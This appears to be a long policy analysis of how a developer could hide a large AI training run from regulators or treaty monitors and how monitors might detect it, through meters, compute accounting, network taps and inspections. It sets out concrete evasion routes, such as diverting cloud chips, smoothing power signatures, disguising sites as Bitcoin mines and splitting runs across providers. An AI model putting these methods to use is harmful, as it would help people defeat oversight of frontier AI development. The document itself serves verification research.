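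The rule still leaves some gaps. A Chinese developer would need 43 rentals just below the limit to complete a 10^26 run in 90 days. The rule counts linked data centers together, even if their only connection is digital, so using all 43 for one run might breach it. But if the sites belonged to unrelated companies, none of them would see the whole run. The rule also doesn't cover data centers inside the United States, because chips installed there have never left the country. And it doesn't limit how much a developer from, say, France or the United States can rent to hide a run from its own regulator.

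The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to advise that providing computing power as a service fell outside its rules. The bureau had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests it doubted that it already had that authority.

### What a developer risks abroad

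Brookings lists several dangers for American companies that build AI data centers overseas. The host country can use its control over the site as leverage. Its laws may force a company to hand over data, and spies or employees may steal the model's weights.

A hidden run is less exposed to some of these dangers because it is short. Brookings worries about dependence that builds up over many years, whereas a developer can finish a 90-day run and leave with the weights. During the run, however, the developer is in a worse position than an ordinary company. If officials seize the chips or demand a copy of the model, the developer can't go to court or ask its own government for help without revealing the run. Renting the chips reduces the loss if the host government turns hostile, but it gives their owner physical access to the machines that hold the weights.

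Moving the run abroad also raises the risk of leaks. A run at home might involve only the developer's staff and suppliers. Sheltering it in another country also involves that country's officials, utility managers and security services, any of whom might tell the monitor or sell the information to a third country.

The site may also be in a dangerous place. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East. Amazon said in September that it could not restore data stored only in one of its UAE zones. A developer could protect its progress by keeping copies of the model elsewhere, but replacing the chips would be much harder. A government that regarded the run as a threat could also target the site.

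### When a host gives way

The monitor's government can also pressure the host country. In the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status in the export control system. The bureau can blacklist foreign companies that take part in the evasion.

On November 12, a few days before the bureau released the rule, Johari said the Malaysian government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix. On November 18 he told data center operators to comply with the new restrictions. After the rule took effect, he said that verification of Speedmatrix was under way with the relevant agencies, and the government began preparing a warning to data centers about companies on the American blacklist. Johari had announced the planned disclosure law before the rule, so the law was not simply a response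 to it.

Malaysia had a lot to lose because its data center industry depends on American chips. A host country that used Chinese chips, or had no AI industry to protect, would have less reason to cooperate. The pressure also came from the US government, which controls the supply of those chips. California has no comparable power over Malaysia, and a treaty body would have to persuade its members to use their own power.

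## Training inside a large cloud fleet

A developer can also train in a publicly known data center. The site has a utility account and tens of thousands of declared AI chips, most of which do lawful work for paying customers. The developer doesn't need a new building, a private power plant or a friendly foreign government. The monitor knows where the load is and that AI chips cause it, but not what the chips are computing.

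Training inside a large cloud fleet undermines the third premise of the detection argument, that the observer can tell the load is AI training. Detection is harder still if other chips in the fleet are openly training models, because the observer then has to tell a forbidden run from permitted ones.

### How a run compares with a company's electricity use

The 10^26 FLOP run in the earlier examples uses about 91 GWh on H100s. According to New Project Media's *Google’s global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year*, Google's data centers used more than 42,000 GWh in 2025, or 91 GWh about every 19 hours. Their annual use grew by 11,800 GWh from 2024, enough for about 130 such runs. Microsoft (2026) reports 37,026 GWh for the year to June 2025, and Meta's *2025 Environmental Data Index* (2025) gives 18,424 GWh for 2024.

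The two companies also publish figures by location, Meta for single campuses and Microsoft for metropolitan areas, which may contain more than one campus.

| Company or place | Period | Electricity use | Share taken by a 91 GWh run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all data centers | 2025 | 42,000 GWh | 0.2% |
| Microsoft, whole company | Year to June 2025 | 37,026 GWh | 0.25% |
| Meta, whole company | 2024 | 18,424 GWh | 0.5% |
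| Microsoft, Boydton, Virginia | Year to June 2025 | 3,114 GWh | 3% |
| Meta, Altoona, Iowa | 2024 | 1,585 GWh | 6% |
| Meta, Forest City, North Carolina | 2024 | 536 GWh | 17% |
| Microsoft, Singapore | Year to June 2025 | 339 GWh | 27% |

The run is too small to notice in the company's total electricity use, but it might be noticeable at a small or stable campus. Forest City used between 493 and 595 GWh in each of the five years to 2024. The run's 91 GWh would have raised its 2024 use to 627 GWh, its highest in those five years. At Altoona, where annual use rose by 342 GWh in 2024, the same run would look like part of the campus's growth.

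Monthly readings would make the run easier to see, because it uses all its energy in 90 days. Forest City drew 61 MW on average in 2024, so an extra 42 MW would have raised its load by more than two thirds. The increase would have been 23% at Altoona and 12% at Boydton.

Company reports are a poor substitute for a utility's monthly readings. Microsoft's latest figures came out in July 2026, a year after the period they cover, and its auditor did not review the figures for each location. Where Microsoft lacks meter data, it estimates a site's electricity use from the site's capacity, so the estimate would not change with how heavily the chips were used. The location figures also leave out leased buildings, and S&P Global (2026) reports that the data centers Microsoft owns account for only about 43% of its electricity use.

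A bigger problem is that all these comparisons assume the run adds to the site's load, which is true only if the developer installs new chips or switches on idle ones. A cloud company can instead move busy chips from customers' work to the hidden run. The site then draws about as much power as before, so even a perfect record of its monthly use would show almost no sign of the run.

### What a meter at the site can show

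A meter can still show whether a site's load matches the chips its owner has declared. A data center with 100,000 H100s should draw about 130 MW when they are all busy. If it draws 180 MW, it probably contains undeclared equipment.

The meter is much less useful for measuring how much the chips have computed. Baker and colleagues note that a chip's utilization can range from less than 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the programming. Moving data to and from memory also takes energy, and chips leak some power even when idle. Running a chip at a higher clock speed raises its power draw faster than its output. A monitor may therefore get several possible operation counts from the same reading, depending, for example, on whether the chips were training a model or answering users' requests.

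The pattern of the power draw over time is more informative, because large training runs synchronize thousands of chips. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, explains that in each round of training, the chips first calculate and then exchange results. The calculations take much more power than the exchange, so the whole cluster's draw rises and falls with each round.

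Inference lacks this shared rhythm because requests arrive at different moments. Its power draw changes more slowly and is usually higher when users are awake.

In a real fleet, several things obscure this difference. A utility meter that records one total every 15 minutes can't show changes that happen over a few seconds. In Epoch AI's design for a 10 GW run, a round lasts about five seconds, so each reading would combine about 180 rounds.

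A faster meter would pick up the swings, but other work at the site makes them a smaller share of the total draw. Suppose 10,000 of the site's 100,000 H100s are training a hidden model and their draw falls by half during each exchange. The site's total would fall by 6.5 MW, or 5%. If the provider is also training permitted models there, the monitor would expect swings anyway.

The daily cycle in power use is no more reliable a signal. A site that serves several continents has users awake at all hours, and a cloud company can fill quiet hours with work that isn't urgent. The resulting load may be as steady as that of a long training run.

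Operators also have a good reason to remove the swings. Swings that repeat at certain critical frequencies can damage equipment on the power grid, and the swings become larger as training runs grow. The engineers therefore examine ways to smooth them using software, chips and the data center's electrical equipment. They aim to protect the grid, but smoothing also leaves a monitor with less evidence of training. As smoothing becomes normal practice, a monitor will learn little from a steady load about whether a site is training models, and couldn't treat smoothing as suspicious.

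### Why reinforcement learning blurs the difference

During reinforcement learning, a model generates attempts at a task the same way it answers customers. A training system then scores each attempt and uses the score to adjust the model's weights.

Generating attempts can take up most of the computation. INTELLECT-2 used four times as much compute for this as for updating the weights. At that ratio, 8 × 10^25 FLOP of a 10^26 FLOP run would look like ordinary inference, and the remaining fifth would produce the synchronized pattern of training. If both kinds of work used the same energy per operation, the part of a 42 MW run that looked like training would draw only about 8 MW.

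California's SB 53 counts reinforcement learning toward its threshold, so the run's size under the law doesn't change. But a monitor that correctly sorted every chip in the fleet into "training" and "inference" would still miss four fifths of this run unless it also knew where the outputs went.

### Making the declared work add up

Since the power draw can't identify the work, a monitor could turn to compute accounting, the method from Baker and colleagues described earlier. It compares the time the chips were busy with the time their declared work should have taken. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

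chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (chip's top speed in operations per hour × utilization)

Suppose a provider has 100,000 H100s and secretly moves 10% of them to a training run. The 10,000 diverted chips would draw 13 MW of the site's 130 MW. At 40% utilization, they would take about 289 days to complete 10^26 FLOP, 29 days to complete 10^25 FLOP, and just under three days to complete 10^24 FLOP.

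In a 30-day month, the whole site has 72 million chip-hours. If the other 90,000 chips also run at 40% utilization, the provider can declare about 9.3 × 10^25 operations, which would account for 64.8 million chip-hours and leave 7.2 million unexplained. A monthly check could expose the run when it is about a tenth complete, early enough to enforce California's threshold. By then, however, the run would have just passed the EU's threshold and reached about ten times the draft treaty's limit.

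This example assumes that the monitor knows the right utilization. Both operators run their declared work at 40% utilization, and the table shows the unexplained share of chip-hours if the monitor assumes a higher figure.

| Utilization the monitor assumes | Honest operator | Operator who diverts 10% of its chips |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 10% |
| 45% | 11% | 20% |
| 50% | 20% | 28% |

If the monitor assumes 50%, the honest operator can't account for a fifth of its chip-hours, the same gap the dishonest operator would have at an assumed 45%. But a low assumption is also risky. An operator who secretly achieved 44.4% could do all the work expected of 100,000 chips on 90,000 of them. Its accounts would balance, so in this example an error of less than five percentage points would hide the whole run.

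Baker and colleagues propose that the monitor assume a utilization near the best operators can achieve in practice for each kind of work. The monitor could help honest operators reach that level, which would also save them electricity. This seems easier for training, where they say utilization of around 50% is already common. A service that keeps spare chips ready so it can answer users quickly may have good reasons for working less efficiently.

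Power readings could supplement these accounts. The monitor could multiply the energy the chips used by an estimate of how many operations they perform per unit of energy, then compare the result with the declared total of operations. However, chips often repeat calculations during training because this can be quicker than storing and retrieving the results. These repeats use energy without adding to the declared work, so the monitor has to decide how many to allow.

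The second way is to compare the power pattern of each group of chips with the pattern its declared work should produce. This could also strengthen the first check, since a programming change that raised utilization above the assumed level might alter the pattern. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to find out whether an operator could fake the expected pattern.

More detailed measurements would be more accurate but harder to collect. A few standard electricity meters may be enough for a whole data center, but then the monitor has to subtract the power that cooling and other equipment use. Measuring individual chips avoids this but may require modifying thousands of servers. Inspectors would also have to check for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

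The larger the fleet, the more precisely a monitor has to account for its chip-hours. At a site as large as Colossus 2, 10,000 H100-equivalents are less than 1% of the capacity, so the monitor would have to account for more than 99% of the site's chip-hours to notice a run of that size. Baker and colleagues expect that small deployments could hide within the margin of error. They designed the method for activities that use thousands of chips for months, as this run does, but at a giant site the run could still be smaller than the margin of error.

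### Recording traffic and re-running the work

The accounts are only useful if the declarations are true, so the monitor re-runs samples of the declared work. If 10% of the declared jobs were false and re-running a false job always revealed it, 44 random samples would give the monitor a 99% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1% were false, it would need about 4,600 samples for the same chance. Sampling the declared jobs would not find a job that the operator left out of the declarations.

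In 2026, researchers proposed closing this gap by recording the data that passes through a data center's cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would intercept all traffic between a site and the outside world. The device would give the monitor a hash of the traffic, a short code calculated from the data. The hash wouldn't reveal the data, but if the operator later changed the recorded data, it would no longer match the hash.

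The operator would keep the full record. The monitor could later choose any part of it, and the operator would have to submit that part to a secure facility. Computers there would check that the submitted part matched the hash and that the declared work produced it. The device would also remove features of the traffic that could carry hidden messages, such as the exact timing of data packets.

The device is meant to stop the operator from secretly sending out the results of a hidden run. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter. Without the device, a 100-gigabit-per-second link, which is typical at the edge of a data center, could send them out in 80 seconds. With it, the operator would have to explain the transfer.

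The run could still take place because the device doesn't record traffic between the chips, though Cankaya and colleagues say they are working on taps for the internal network. An operator could also carry the weights out on a disk, so the proposal assumes that someone is guarding the building. The results may not need to leave, and under a ban on training, the run would be a violation even if the weights stayed inside.

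The device exists only as a design. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that building a demonstration model would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a possible complete system. Network taps would record all traffic, and the monitor would later pick random samples for an isolated facility to re-run and check. Only a result in an agreed format would leave that facility. The taps should work with existing chips, take weeks or months to install, and cost less than 10% as much as the hardware they monitor, ideally less than 1%. These are targets, not test results. The overview is a working draft that invites readers to point out mistakes, and it does not settle how to protect the equipment while companies build, ship and install it.

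The overview also argues that simpler kinds of verification reveal too little about which models are running and for what purpose. These measure totals, such as the compute used to train a model or the share of a fleet's work that is training. The overview's system would instead identify each calculation by a model, although the author asks readers whether this is too ambitious.

Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might be able to fool these systems by faking records of training that never happened, in a way that passes a partial re-run. Chips also don't always produce the same result twice, so a mismatch may be innocent. The overview acknowledges that a guilty operator could blame a malfunction, while a monitor who treated every fault as cheating would soon destroy the agreement. It proposes testing the system to learn what typical faults look like, and agreeing beforehand how to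 investigate mismatches.

Even a perfect re-run would show only that a particular program produced a particular output. Someone would still have to decide whether the program was part of a training run. With reinforcement learning, a single sample might contain only a model attempting a task.

The operator would also have to trust the system with its secrets and its customers' messages. Rival states might accept this in a treaty. Neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act requires operators to install such equipment, so in California and Europe a monitor would have to rely on records that cloud companies already keep.

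### Who is hiding the run

A cloud provider that hides its own training run controls almost all the evidence. It assigns work to the chips, keeps the logs, reads the meters inside the building and writes the declarations. It can record the run as service to customers or routine research. The utility has an independent record of electricity use, but that record looks normal if the provider has only moved chips from one job to another.

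The provider is most vulnerable to exposure by its own staff. It would have to withhold 10,000 chips from customers for more than nine months, and the engineers who plan capacity would notice. Baker and colleagues point out that an employee who is unaware of a violation may still know facts that contradict a declaration. Here, an engineer might know only that some chips declared as serving customers had not been available to customers since spring.

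To protect informants, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring the operator to send relevant employees on regular visits to a building that the monitor secures. Since many employees would go, a visit would not mark anyone as an informant.

A customer who wants to hide a run must hide it from the cloud provider, which can monitor it more closely than any utility or satellite could. The provider has the usage logs described earlier and the customer's bill, which would show about 69 million H100-hours for a 10^26 FLOP run. A request for 32,000 closely linked chips for 90 days would also be hard to pass off as a small workload. The customer can reduce what each provider sees by dividing the run among several of them.

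The provider may be technically unable, or contractually forbidden, to look at the customer's code and data. For example, a set of security features called Confidential Computing hides customers' work from the owner of the chips they rent. Businesses have good reasons to want this, but it also helps a customer hide a training run.

The same features could eventually help the monitor. Baker and colleagues describe chips that would sign a certificate for each job, recording which code and data produced the result. The monitor could check the certificate without seeing the customer's secrets. But current chips are probably too easy to hack for this. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of these features in 2024.

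A regulator that suspects a customer can require the cloud provider to report unusually large jobs. If the provider itself is the suspect, its reports are weak evidence, and the monitor needs information from staff, inspections or its own instruments.

A monitor may not know at first whether the cloud provider or its customer is responsible for a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest using the duty to report as a test. The provider should normally discover a violation on its own chips before an international monitor does. If it reports the customer, the customer is probably to blame, and if it says nothing, it may be complicit. This test is reasonable when one customer has rented 32,000 chips in its own name. If the customer used Confidential Computing and rented a tenth of the chips from each of ten providers, a provider's silence would be much weaker evidence of complicity.

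## Passing an AI site off as something else

A developer can leave a site and its electricity use visible but falsely claim that the site is a Bitcoin mine or a factory. This targets the third premise of the detection argument, that the observer can tell the load is AI training. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a utility can see a constant 10 MW load but can't tell from its size that it comes from AI.

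Some covers are wholly false, such as a supposed Bitcoin mine that contains no mining machines. Others are true but incomplete, as when most of a site's buildings mine Bitcoin and one trains a model. A monitor can refute a wholly false cover by showing that the claimed activity isn't taking place. If the activity is real, the monitor has to show that it doesn't account for all the electricity, which is much harder.

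### How well each cover fits

An AI training site draws a lot of power day and night, uses it in a small building, and receives very expensive servers. The table gives rough figures for other kinds of sites.

| Cover | Usual power | Load over time | Buildings and cooling | Deliveries and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mine | 10 to 700 MW | Constant, except when power is expensive | Plain sheds with fans, or outdoor coolers if the machines are liquid-cooled | Cheap mining machines; a few technicians |
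| Scientific supercomputer | 5 to 40 MW | Fairly steady | One hall, liquid cooling | Often the same chips as an AI site; many outside users |
| Ordinary data center | 1 to over 100 MW | Steady, often with a small daily cycle | Large halls, chillers, backup generators | Ordinary servers; technicians and many customers |
| Aluminium smelter | Over 100 MW | Almost constant | Sheds hundreds of meters long, fume treatment | Ore and carbon in, metal out; hundreds of workers |
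| Military base | A few MW to about 100 MW | Varies with the time of day and season | Many kinds | Hard to observe |

Heavy industry is the easiest cover to disprove because it moves large amounts of material in and out. Making a tonne of aluminium takes about 14 megawatt-hours of electricity and nearly two tonnes of alumina, the refined ore. A smelter drawing 42 MW would take in about 140 tonnes of alumina a day and send out about 70 tonnes of metal. If no such shipments arrive or leave, the site is not a smelter.

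Other industrial processes should produce intense heat. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that SatVu plans to monitor blast furnaces and cement kilns from orbit. Such images could expose a supposed steelworks with no working furnace. Koopmanschap and Barten also describe sensors that pick up vibrations, noise and electromagnetic emissions, which might help distinguish cooling fans from heavy machinery.

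A developer would do better to share the site of a real factory. A 42 MW computing hall beside a 500 MW smelter adds only 8% to the load. The monitor could compare the smelter's metal output with its electricity use, but smelters need from about 13 to 15 megawatt-hours per tonne, so the extra 8% could pass for the inefficiency of an older plant.

An ordinary data center is a better disguise because an AI site is much like one. The main discrepancy is density. Ordinary servers drawing 35 MW would fill about 3,500 racks, while 32,000 H100s fit into about 1,000. The AI site would look too small for its power draw unless the developer paid for a larger building and left much of it empty. Purchase records would contradict the claim more clearly, since a web-hosting business has no use for 32,000 AI chips.

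An AI site on a military base hardly needs a cover story, because governments seldom explain what each building on a base is for. The most suspicious sign would be a new substation or cooling plant far larger than the base's known population and equipment require. Even then, the monitor would know only that something there uses a lot of power.

A Bitcoin mine may be the best private cover for an AI site that draws tens or hundreds of megawatts. Like an AI site, it consists of thousands of computers that run around the clock and turn electricity into heat. But a mine should also earn Bitcoin, so a lack of such income would indicate that a site isn't mining. With modern machines, a 42 MW mine would earn very roughly one coin a day, or about $6 million worth over 90 days at mid-2026 prices. However, a developer could buy coins, claim to have mined them, and lose little money by reselling them.

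The hardware is harder to explain, because mining machines can't train AI models. A 42 MW mine needs about 12,000 mining machines, worth perhaps $40 million, while 32,000 H100s cost more than $1 billion.

### How companies turn Bitcoin mines into AI sites

Many mining companies have openly moved into AI, mainly because they already have what AI companies lack. Fortune's *CoreWeave's $9 billion acquisition of Core Scientific gives an AI roadmap* (2025) reports the view that only miners can offer both enough power and enough space. It lists Hive, TeraWulf and Galaxy among the miners with AI plans. (Core Scientific's shareholders later rejected the acquisition in the headline.)

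A small conversion can leave most of a bitcoin mine unchanged, as at Rockdale, Texas. Riot Platforms owns the mine there, which stands on the grounds of a former aluminium smelter and has a 700 MW grid connection. In January 2026 the chipmaker AMD leased 25 MW of IT power at the site. According to *Riot Announces Fee Simple Acquisition of Land and First Data Center Lease* (2026), Riot was already refitting an existing building and expected to finish in May. The refit would cost $89.8 million, or $3.6 million per megawatt, not counting the chips.

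AMD later took another 25 MW. The second refit costs less, about $3.3 million per megawatt, because Riot prepared the building during the first, as its chief executive explains in MarketBeat's *Riot Platforms Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*.

Riot kept mining Bitcoin after it delivered AMD's initial 25 MW. In the third quarter of 2026, the first full quarter after that delivery, it earned $116.0 million from Bitcoin and $18.4 million from data centers (Riot Platforms, 2026). The Energy Mag's *Riot Platforms Details Q2 2026 Results* (2026) reports that its mines in Texas and Kentucky use immersion cooling, in which the machines sit in tanks of liquid. The liquid has to release its heat outdoors, so such a mine already has some of the equipment an analyst would expect at an AI site.

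A miner could try the same thing in secret. About 23,000 H100s could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about four months. They would need 25 MW of IT power, or about 30 MW with cooling, which is 4% of Rockdale's grid connection. The site would still mine Bitcoin, so its coins, machines and public accounts would be consistent with the cover story.

Larger conversions are easier to see. In Afton, Texas, Galaxy is converting a former mine for CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. Epoch AI's *Coreweave Helios* traces the work through satellite images:

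| Date | What the images showed |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Workers had cleared land for more buildings |
| August 2025 | Pads for backup generators and steel frames for chillers |
| April 2026 | A large white-roofed hall with rows of equipment on both sides |
| June 2026 | The first building looked complete, but work continued around it |

Epoch AI puts the first building at 132 MW of IT power, enough for about 160,000 H100-equivalents. The images never showed it starting up, so Epoch AI estimated a start date of August 30 by adding two months to the company's schedule. It suggests that the user is OpenAI but calls this "speculative". Outside analysts had tracked the openly announced site for more than a year and still could not say for certain who was using it.

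Rockdale will also get a new building. Riot Platforms (2026) announced a 191 MW lease with an unnamed AI company in August, and Pulse 2.0's *Riot Platforms* describes the project as purpose-built. A hidden conversion therefore seems most plausible at tens of megawatts, where the developer can reuse an old building. Even at that size, new chillers or generators could reveal the conversion. The developer could leave out the generators, because training can restart from a saved copy of the model after a power cut.

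Miners most want to keep their grid connections. Core Scientific is converting most of its mines and aims to keep its access to electricity as it does so. By March 2026 it had energized about 350 MW of the 590 MW it had promised CoreWeave. At Riot's other Texas site, Corsicana, the AI company that leased the 191 MW at Rockdale will install its own modular computing units on 910 MW of prepared pads. Riot will keep the high-voltage equipment and pass on the cost of power, so it can know how much electricity the tenant uses without running any of the tenant's computers.

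A developer that reuses a cryptocurrency mine's grid connection already has a substation and has no reason to ask the utility for more power, so the monitor loses one of its best early warnings. But conversions leave financial evidence. Core Scientific had to restate its accounts in early 2026 because it had overstated the value of assets it planned to demolish. A public company that secretly gutted a mine would have to hide similar losses from its auditors.

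So many miners have made this change that a mine is also a less convincing cover than it once was. An analyst who sees chillers being installed at a mine will probably think of AI first.

### What the heat image of Rockdale shows

In December 2025, SatVu (2025) released a 3.5-meter-resolution thermal image of a large Bitcoin mine in Rockdale. The image shows heat from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, so a viewer can tell which parts of the site were running. SatVu did not name the owner, but *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that Riot's mine is in Rockdale.

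The image is older than its release date suggests. It came from HotSat-1, a satellite whose camera later failed, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*. It was probably taken in 2023, before AMD arrived at the site.

The image is good evidence that the site was active, but it can't show what the site was used for. SatVu could label it a Bitcoin mine because people already knew what it was. If the same buildings had held AI chips drawing the same power, their chillers and transformers would have been about as warm. An image taken now would probably show AMD's section as one more active area.

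Repeated images could test a cover story better. SatVu suggests checking whether an operator's claimed capacity matches the heat its site gives off. A monitor could also check whether a supposed mine shuts down when electricity is expensive. Riot earned $24.7 million in credits for cutting its power use in the third quarter of 2026, about a fifth of its mining revenue, so a Texas mine that never cut its load would be forgoing income it could easily earn. Lagonsin says SatVu hopes eventually to photograph a site up to 20 times a day. That would be often enough to catch many of these shutdowns.

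A careful developer could still pass this test with little delay to training. If it paused training for 5% of the time to imitate a mine, a 90-day run would take about 95 days. At a site that also mined Bitcoin, it could instead switch off the mining machines and keep training. The site's load would then fall sharply, as a mine's would, and the remaining 30 MW might look like cooling, offices or machines on a different contract.

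### Supercomputers that do both science and AI

A supercomputer is the hardest case to detect because the site can really be used for science, as its operators say. Many scientific machines now use the same chips as AI companies. Switzerland's Alps supercomputer has about 10,750 Nvidia chips comparable to the H100. It serves weather forecasters and other scientists, and researchers also used it to train Apertus, an open language model with 70 billion parameters. Training on 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text) took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, six times the limit in the draft treaty. The project was public, but the building would have looked much the same from outside without it.

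At 40% utilization, a machine of this size passes the draft treaty's limit in less than three days, so a state could fit a run that exceeds the limit into a gap in the scientific schedule. A run above California's threshold would occupy the machine for most of a year, and the scientists waiting to use it would notice.

None of the outside signs discussed so far shows for certain what such a machine is doing. There is a good reason for its power draw, cooling plant and AI chips, and its staff know how to program the chips. The data that chips exchange during training stays on the internal network, where Koopmanschap and Barten say outsiders can't see it.

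A power meter inside the building may also fail to identify AI training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a meter separate from the chips can detect synchronized training hidden in work declared as inference. But training is harder to distinguish from scientific computing, because large simulations also make thousands of chips calculate and exchange data in step.

The choice of chips is a partial clue to what a site is for. Many simulations need very precise 64-bit arithmetic, while AI training uses shorter, less precise numbers. Some recent AI chips, such as Nvidia's B300, are poor at 64-bit arithmetic, so it would be odd for a physics laboratory to buy a hall full of them. But a laboratory that openly does both kinds of work could justify buying either kind of chip.

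Scher and Thiergart propose banning AI data centers from sharing a site with other computing, arguing that other power-hungry work would make power readings for the whole building useless. They rate the rule as highly feasible within one to two years. It would suit commercial data centers, but the operators of a supercomputer like Alps would have to give up AI or buy a second machine. Many scientists also use AI as part of their simulations, so AI and simulation work may be impossible to separate.

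### Should a monitor be able to inspect on demand?

Inspecting a site is the most direct way to test its stated purpose. Wasil and colleagues describe challenge inspections, which a treaty body can demand at short notice when it suspects a violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows these, while the New START nuclear treaty allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections each per year, with strict rules about what inspectors could count.

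The main argument for inspection is that it makes most false covers useless. A fake cryptocurrency mine may look convincing in satellite images, but an inspector inside will find AI servers instead of mining machines. A developer who expected inspections would have to keep a real mine running on the site or choose a different method.

Advance warning of an inspection would be of limited use to a developer disguising an AI site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, up to five days can pass between the notice of a challenge inspection and the inspectors' entry. A developer could erase its records in that time, but to make a 42 MW site look like a cryptocurrency mine, it would also have to remove about 4,000 AI servers, weighing some 500 tonnes in total, and install 12,000 mining machines while the monitor watched the gates.

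States object that inspectors could learn too much. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that governments may see inspections as intrusions on their sovereignty, and Baker and colleagues warn that unrestrained verification could expose sensitive information. A rival could also demand inspections mainly to spy.

How serious this objection is depends on what the site claims to be. An inspector can check a supposed mine or smelter just by seeing what kind of machines are inside, without reading code or copying data. Wasil and colleagues suggest this kind of limited access, which would reveal whether a forbidden run was under way but not exactly what other work the site did.

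Limited access works badly for a supercomputer because seeing the chips is not enough. The inspector needs to know which programs ran on them, and those programs may be secret. El Capitan, an American supercomputer that draws about 30 MW, simulates nuclear weapons. The United States would not let Chinese inspectors examine El Capitan's programs, and China would presumably protect its own machines likewise. Scher and Thiergart would keep AI data centers away from sensitive military sites for this reason, but that rule covers only sites that a state admits are AI data centers.

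Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as nuclear agreements do, so a guilty state couldn't simply refuse inspections without raising suspicion. But innocent states may also refuse, to protect their secrets. Suppose a monitor asks to inspect 100 innocent sites and one guilty one. If states refuse access to the guilty site and to 10% of the innocent ones, only one refusal in 11 involves the guilty site. At New START's rate of 18 inspections a year, visiting all 101 sites would take more than five years.

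The right to inspect may also go unused. In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no member requested a challenge inspection, partly because a wrong accusation would be embarrassing. New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and the war in Ukraine then kept them from resuming.

Most governments can send a fire or electrical inspector into a commercial building in their own country without negotiating a treaty, and one visit would expose a fake mine. A real mine with one hall of AI chips would be harder to expose, because the owner could say that, like Riot, it had rented a hall to a customer.

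## What hiding a run costs

Renting extra rooms, running private generators or filling a hall with real mining machines costs money that an open project would not spend. The cost premium is the extra money, time and lost model quality of a hidden run compared with an open run of the same nominal compute. It has up to six parts:

- extra chips, to make up for the computation that a scattered run wastes
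- private power
- duplicated sites and staff
- dearer chips, if the developer has to buy them on the black market
- delay
- a worse model

Rahman estimates the cost of the extra chips and the loss in model quality. Banks and energy analysts publish the cost of private power, and journalists report black-market chip prices. There seems to be no published estimate of what rent, repairs and cover stories would cost for many small sites. Delay has no market price, but its cost can be roughly estimated from growth rates for chips and software.

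### Extra chips for small nodes

Rahman's dollar figures cover only hardware. Rahman multiplies the price of a chip, such as $25,000 for an H100, by 1.64 to include the server and by 1.23 to include the rest of the cluster. An installed H100 therefore costs about $50,000, of which $41,000 is for the chip and its share of the server. A purchase order in an American criminal case suggests that the $41,000 is about right or slightly high. According to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*, the defendant bought 27 H100 servers for about $7.6 million, or about $35,000 per chip if each server held the usual eight.

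The table shows the cheapest hardware for five sizes of run. No node exceeds the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, and no run lasts longer than 740 days. The third and fifth columns are calculated from Rahman's figures. The third compares the cost with that of the same computation on the same type of chip in one building.

| Compute reached | Hardware cost | Multiple of single-building cost | Quality-adjusted compute | Cost per 10^24 quality-adjusted FLOP |
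|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | $1.6 million | 1.3 | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | $1.2 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | $31 million | 2.7 | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP | $4.8 million |
| 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | $91 million | 3.9 | 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP | $12 million |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | $441 million | 6.6 | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | $37 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | $3.8 billion | 38 | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | $180 million |

The cost per unit of useful training rises about 150-fold from the first row to the last. At first the main reason is the growing loss from averaging more copies of the model. The jump in the last row comes mostly from splitting each copy between two nodes, which seems to leave the chips waiting for data most of the time.

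The last row looks even worse when judged by the finished model. One building with $21 million to $41 million worth of H100s could train an equally good model in the same 740 days. (The lower figure assumes 8-bit arithmetic, as Rahman does. The higher one assumes the slower 16-bit arithmetic behind the other examples.)

These costs depend heavily on the speed of the internet connection. The table assumes 100 megabits per second, and Rahman estimates that a 10^25 FLOP run at that speed would cost about three times as much as one in a single building. The hardware would cost $2.8 billion at 10 megabits per second and $13 million at 1 gigabit per second, the latter about 1.2 times the single-building cost. A fast connection costs almost nothing compared with the $800,000 or more of hardware in each node, so the threefold estimate is probably too high for a developer who can choose where to put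 its nodes.

The cost of hiding a run also depends on what the rule limits. The draft treaty limits only a node's computing speed, so a node can hold 50 older A100 chips, which together have three times as much memory as 16 H100s and allow a bigger model. Rahman proposes also limiting each undeclared node to 1,280 gigabytes of memory. This would raise the cost of a 10^25 run by roughly 50%, and the developer would need about five times as many nodes for a model of the same quality.

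Over 740 days, sites, staff and electricity add about $5 million to the 34-node run and $690 million to the 4,706-node run, or 16% and 18% of the hardware cost. These estimates are based on assumed costs of $50,000 a year for each room, $150,000 a year for a technician who looks after about 20 rooms, and $80 per megawatt-hour for electricity. Secrecy could make the rooms and technicians more expensive.

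### The price of private power

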